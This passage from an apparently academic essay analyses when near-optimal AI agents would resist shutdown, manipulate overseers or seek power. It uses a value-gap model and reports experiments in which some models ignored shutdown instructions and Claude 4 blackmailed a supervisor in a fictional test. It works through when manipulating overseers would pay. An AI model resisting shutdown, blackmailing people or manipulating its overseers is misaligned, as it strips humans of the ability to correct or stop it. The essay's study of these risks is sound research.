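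Suppose 800 people out of 8 billion can override the agent, and that manipulating them would reduce their welfare to zero but harm nobody else. If everyone has equal welfare and total welfare is the sum, manipulating them lowers the total by one ten-millionth. If the agent also expects to raise total welfare by 5% once nobody can interfere, the value gap is almost exactly 5%. With a slack of 1%, it has to manipulate them with probability at least 0.8. The harm to the overseers alone would deter a maximizer only if 5% of humanity, or 400 million people, held the override.

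The calculation changes if the agent expects its overseers to correct some of its mistakes. Losing those corrections would harm everyone, not just 800 people. If the agent thinks the corrections add 6% to total welfare, manipulating the overseers to gain 5% would lose more than it gains, however few overseers there are.

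## Whether the gap predicts behavior

Every example so far began by stating the agent's utility function and its slack. A real machine doesn't come with those numbers. To predict that it will resist shutdown or acquire resources, an observer has to defend four premises:

1. The agent's policy has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value, as measured by a utility function $U$.
2. $U$ ranks outcomes and gives the instrumental action no weight of its own.
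3. The agent knows about the action and can perform it.
4. The value gap $\Delta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$.

If the agent is certain to face the choice exactly once, it then takes the action with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/\Delta$.

The proof uses only the slack and the gap, but the observer needs the other two premises to get those numbers right. If $U$ gives some weight to the switch itself, the gap differs from the one calculated from outcomes alone. If the agent has never thought of disabling the switch, it may fall short of the best value by more than its supposed slack. When a machine doesn't act as predicted, at least one premise was false, so the argument is useful only if someone can check the premises before the machine acts.

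### Measuring slack in advance

Suppose an observer sees the archive machine leave its switch alone at a loss of 0.02, and concludes that its slack is at least 0.02. Disabling the switch would have been consistent with any amount of slack, because even an agent with plenty of slack may take its best option. She hasn't predicted anything, since neither action could have proved her wrong. To make a prediction, she needs to estimate the machine's slack from its other choices.

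Other choices, though, give only a lower limit on the loss a machine will tolerate. A machine that loses 0.001 per job through poor scanner settings tolerates at least that much, but it might also tolerate a loss of 0.05 if a choice involving one came up.

A bigger difficulty is that the shortfall may depend on the kind of action. Suppose the machine can reach a switch in one job out of ten, and disabling it there is worth 0.2, so the gap averaged over all jobs is 0.02. An observer who watches only the other nine jobs sees an average shortfall of 0.001. She assumes the machine's average shortfall over all jobs is no larger than that, and predicts that it will disable the switch at least 95% of the time. But its engineers trained it on the records of careful clerks who never touched a switch, and it never touches one either. Its shortfall over all jobs is about 0.021, nearly all of it from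 the jobs where it could reach a switch.

A trained refusal has the same effect as this habit of imitation. Training can also have the opposite effect. A machine that has learned to finish whatever it starts might disable the switch even when complying would be slightly better by its own utility function. An observer could measure random errors in all sorts of choices, but could detect a habit about switches only in choices that involve them.

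It may also be unclear which function the agent nearly maximizes. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) warns against confusing what developers reward during training with what a system learns to pursue. In one example, an agent learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Calculating this agent's value gap from chests alone would give a fourth key no value in a game with three chests.

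Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. That seems right for keys and chests. But several utility functions can fit the same past behavior, and even small differences between them can change the gap.

### Goals that count the action itself

Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank may partly concern the act itself, whatever comes of it. Let $w$ be the utility an agent loses just by taking the instrumental action, and let $\Delta$ be the gap calculated from outcomes alone. The action is then forced only if

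$$\Delta>w+\varepsilon.$$

With $\Delta=0.2$ and a slack of 0.01, an aversion changes the agent's behavior as follows:

| Weight against the action $w$ | Gap with the aversion counted | Lowest acceptable probability of acting | Lowest acceptable probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

A strong enough aversion therefore fits the theory, because it changes $U$ and so changes the gap. In the last row, the agent has to comply most of the time.

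A large enough gain can outweigh a fixed aversion. If the action gained 2 instead of 0.2, an aversion with a weight of 0.3 would leave a gap of 1.7. Thorstad writes that he might sometimes bend his scruples but wouldn't abandon them even for great gain. A scruple that firm has to grow with the harm done or work as a rule that no gain can override. Thorstad calls the opposite case "rapid swamping", in which an agent's other goals can become valuable enough to outweigh the disempowerment of humanity.

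Thorstad mainly asks for an argument about *how much* power an agent would seek. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that many agents would seek that much power, not just some. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about nation-states. A state can want power without obliterating every competitor, since it may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

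Slack partly answers the question of degree. If an agent with the bounded goal $R/(R+1)$ holds one unit of resources and could safely acquire a billion, the best value it can reach is almost exactly 1.

| Slack | Units that are enough |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 999 |
| 0 | the full billion |

An agent with a slack of 0.1 must acquire resources, but it can stop at nine units. If its utility were linear and its slack were 10% of the best value, it would need 900 million units. So premises can show that an agent seeks power without showing that it seeks much power.

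### Aversion, attraction and ignorance

Tarsney also considers agents that care about the act of seeking power and not just its results. He accepts that no argument from usefulness alone can guarantee that such an agent will take a particular action, because it might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to that action. But he adds that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. Since power is also useful, such agents might still be more likely to seek it than not.

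We can use a simple model to see how much this reply supports. Suppose an action's outcomes add 0.2 in value and the agent has a slack of 0.05. Suppose also that the agent's attitude toward the action itself is equally likely to fall anywhere between an attraction of strength $W$ and an aversion of strength $W$.

| Strongest possible feeling $W$ | Agents that have to act, at least sometimes | Agents that have to comply, at least sometimes | Agents free to do either |
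|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 37.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 50.75% | 48.75% | 0.5% |

In every row, more agents have to act than have to comply, as Tarsney suggests. But when agents' preferences about the action itself are strong compared with what it gains them, the majority is tiny, and an observer who knows only the gap could predict their behavior little better than chance.

The reply also depends on our really not knowing what the system will value, but developers choose the training and can try to instill an aversion to seizing power. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more ways to rearrange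 the values so that he prefers a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

Tarsney allows that future AI agents may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power, and he doesn't claim that their goals will be anything like random. The dispute is therefore mostly about how reliably training can produce values that discourage power-seeking, which neither argument settles.

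Thorstad cites a conversation with GPT-4o as evidence that language models understand human values. He used an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors to test treatments. Asked whether it would consider this, GPT-4o refused and explained that the purpose was to save lives. The answer suggests that the model can identify why the plan is wrong. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do while pursuing a real goal, because refusing did not set back any goal GPT-4o was pursuing.

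### The gap an agent believes in

An agent acts on its own estimate of the gap, which may be far from the true value. The machine that loses 0.6 by submitting to a shutdown attempt has a slack of 0.01 for its whole policy. If attempts come in one job out of a hundred, the gap measured from the start is 0.006, so the machine can always submit. If it wrongly believes that attempts come in every second job, it estimates the gap at 0.3 and plans to resist at least 97% of them. A machine that wrongly believes its switch is disconnected estimates the gap at zero, however much it would actually lose from a shutdown.

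The premise that the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value is ambiguous for the same reason. An agent can be nearly optimal according to its own beliefs but far from optimal in fact. An observer needs the agent's probabilities to predict its behavior, and the real probabilities to predict how well it will do.

A request to shut down can change what an agent believes, since it may be a sign that continuing is dangerous. Thorstad argues that it can also change what the agent values. His dog prefers eating something off the pavement to leaving it alone, but drops it when asked, so the dog's preference depends on whether there has been a request. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes might likewise be indifferent to tampering with a switch until someone asks it not to.

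In that case, the gap before a request is a poor guide to the gap after one. Suppose the archive machine gains 0.6 by ignoring an order to stop but loses 0.7 for disobeying. Once it receives the order, complying is its best option. Before then, it still has a reason to prevent the order. If the chance of an order is 10%, the machine gains 0.06 on average by preventing it, and a machine with a slack of 0.01 has to do so with probability at least 0.83 unless it also loses value by preventing orders. Thorstad's definition of a well-behaved agent requires it to shut down on request and not to try to prevent the request.

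### Random desires

The remaining premise is that the gap exceeds the slack. How likely this is for an agent with unknown goals depends on how those goals arise. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Averaged over possible draws, she likes every future equally, and how much she likes one future is independent of how much she likes another. A future's description can include what Sia did to bring it about, so she may care about her own actions.

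In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. A guaranteed outcome might be wonderful or terrible to her, while the value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, so it tends to be less extreme. The action with the wider range of possible values is therefore more likely to be the best or the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, her probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%, from the action that leaves the least to chance to the one that leaves the most.

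None of the three comes close to certainty, but Sia chooses any given action with probability at least 25% when there are three options and at least 12.5% when there are four. An action beats each rival with probability one-half, and beating one is evidence that Sia values the action highly, which makes it more likely to beat the next. With $n$ options, the probability that it beats every rival is therefore at least $(1/2)^{n-1}$.

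Gallow does find biases in longer decisions. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favorite, she waits on the first day 90% of the time. She also tends to preserve her present desires. In a simple case, she can keep them and choose between two outcomes, or change them and end up with a third. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

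But a bias toward having more choices isn't a bias toward survival. In another of his examples, Sia can play it safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Roulette may give her many more choices, so she is more likely to play it.

Gallow also stresses that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to choose it.

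His model covers exact maximizers, but slack is easy to add. Suppose Sia chooses between two actions, each leading to one of $m$ equally likely futures, with no futures in common. The value she places on each future is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and her slack is 0.5.

| Futures per action | Typical difference in value between the actions (standard deviation) | Chance that slack covers the difference |
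|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.14 | more than 99.9% |

When each action could lead to a hundred unrelated futures, their good and bad points nearly cancel out, so a near-maximizer can almost always choose either action. When each action has only one possible result, the same agent usually has just one acceptable choice.

The cancellation depends on the futures being unrelated. If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, controlling more steel improves thousands of possible futures at once, and averaging over them doesn't remove the advantage. Such an agent is very different from Sia, even though both have the same options.

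### Theorems about the best policy and agents that learned

Turner and his colleagues proved theorems about how many goals make an action optimal. One of Thorstad's objections is that this number depends on how someone models the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favor entering it. Then either the danger has a simple remedy, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, in which case counting them is not a good guide to behavior.

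Dividing shutdown into a thousand states of equal value doesn't change the value gap, because the best compliant value stays the same. However, predicting behavior from the gap still requires knowing how much the agent values those states.

Turner later doubted that optimal policies were the right thing to study. A critic had argued that the best policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complicated and need unlimited computation. The critic thought such a policy was more like a cheat sheet than a skill, so studying it would teach us little about a system that had to learn. Turner disagreed at the time, partly because people often train systems with methods meant to approach the optimum. He eventually wrote that the critic had been right and that his own mistake had made his work much less useful.

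The critic also objected to the theory's use of near-optimal policies. He thought that allowing for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ would barely improve the theory. That complaint is fair if the shortfall is tiny and measured against the training reward. A trained system might be far from the best policy for that reward, and then it wouldn't meet the assumption of a small shortfall, however carefully someone calculates the value gap.

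Turner still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for the utility function an agent uses internally when it plans, defined over its own concepts. The argument from the value gap likewise requires $U$ to be the function that guides the agent's choices, which developers can't simply copy from their training code. The critic also suggested that training might more readily produce agents that follow rules than agents that plan toward outcomes. A rule-following agent may have no such function.

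### Goals with enormous gaps

These difficulties matter less if the gap is very large. Suppose an agent has almost nothing by its own standards when it complies, and could get almost everything by seizing resources, so the gap is 0.99. With a slack of 0.01, it has to try with a probability of at least about 0.99. That minimum falls to about 0.9 with a slack of 0.1, and to about 0.7 with a slack of 0.3, which few people would call near-maximizing. An observer therefore doesn't need a precise measure of slack to predict that the agent will probably try to seize resources.

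A moderate aversion to the action also does little to prevent it. If the agent loses 0.5 in value by taking the action, the gap is still 0.49, and with a slack of 0.01 the agent must take it with probability at least 0.98.

This is the best case for applying arguments about maximizers to imperfect agents. Turner made a related argument while he was still defending his theorems. For most goals drawn at random, people can think of something better for the agent than being shut down, so a more capable agent should be able to as well. That supports the premise about knowledge and suggests that the gap is above zero, but it doesn't establish that the gap is large.

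The calculation also assumes that the agent wants something on that scale, can probably get it, and has no decent way of getting it with permission. Thorstad's demand for an argument about degree applies to the first assumption. A system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea has a goal its designers didn't intend, but that doesn't show whether it would want to rule the world to get people to drink more of it.

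### Shutdown tests on language models

Experiments on language models can test part of this directly. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Schlatter and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 trials of a setup in which asking for the next math problem triggered a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted about nine times in ten when they had not yet been told to allow the shutdown.

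The researchers then changed the instructions. Thorstad gives the rates when the user's message told the models to comply:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | not given | not given | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over any other instruction | not given | not given | 2% |

An earlier report on the experiments by Palisade Research, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, used a similar series of increasingly firm instructions. Clearer wording reduced resistance there too, but didn't always end it.

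The math problems were the same under every instruction, so the number of answers a model could gain by continuing didn't change. If Grok 4's choices had depended only on the number of problems solved, a firmer instruction shouldn't have cut its resistance from 72% to 2%. The model must also have given weight to obeying the instruction, or the firmer wording must have changed what it treated as its task. Under the softmax rule, an agent takes the better of two options more than half the time, so the drop would mean that shutting down had become the better option.

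Another result is harder to explain with a value gap. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The placement doesn't change how many problems remain to be solved. It may change how much weight a model gives the instruction, but the researchers expected models to give it more weight in the system prompt.

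*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offers a simpler explanation for the resistance. The team read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced in Palisade's set-up. The model seemed to be misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting when the team made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. Palisade's researchers don't dispute that the models were trying to complete a task, and they say they never claimed to have found a general desire to survive.

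The instrumental argument doesn't require a desire for self-preservation. A machine that resists shutdown only because it wants to finish its math problems fits the argument. Ambiguous instructions leave the model to decide what the goal is, and therefore how large the gap is. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that a model may see that avoiding shutdown is useful for many goals but not consider this a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. Both this reading and DeepMind's predict that clear instructions will stop the resistance, so the fact that they did doesn't show which reading is right.

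Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single task in which continuing did no significant harm. He also points out that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. The models named here all date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

He also discusses a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. In Anthropic's tests of this kind, models sometimes resorted to blackmail when replacement was the only threat. Comparing that threat with others tests how models respond to different kinds of loss, but it doesn't measure how resistance varies with the size of the loss.

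The math experiments don't measure that either. They varied the instructions and not the gain from continuing, so they can't show whether behavior followed the size of the gain. One could test this by giving every model the same instruction and changing only the number of problems left. Suppose each solved problem is worth 1 to the model and a shutdown loses all those that remain. Four kinds of agent would then behave differently:

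| Type of agent | 1 problem left | 10 problems left | 100 problems left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack of 5 problems | may always comply | resists at least 50% of the time | resists at least 95% of the time |
| No slack, but disobeying loses 20 | complies | complies | resists |
| Always obeys the instruction | complies | complies | complies |
| Finishes tasks from habit, 90% of the time | resists 90% of the time | resists 90% of the time | resists 90% of the time |

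A test with ten problems left couldn't distinguish an agent that dislikes disobeying from one that always obeys; that would take the longer list of problems. If resistance stayed at 90% no matter how many problems remained, habit would explain it better than the value gap.
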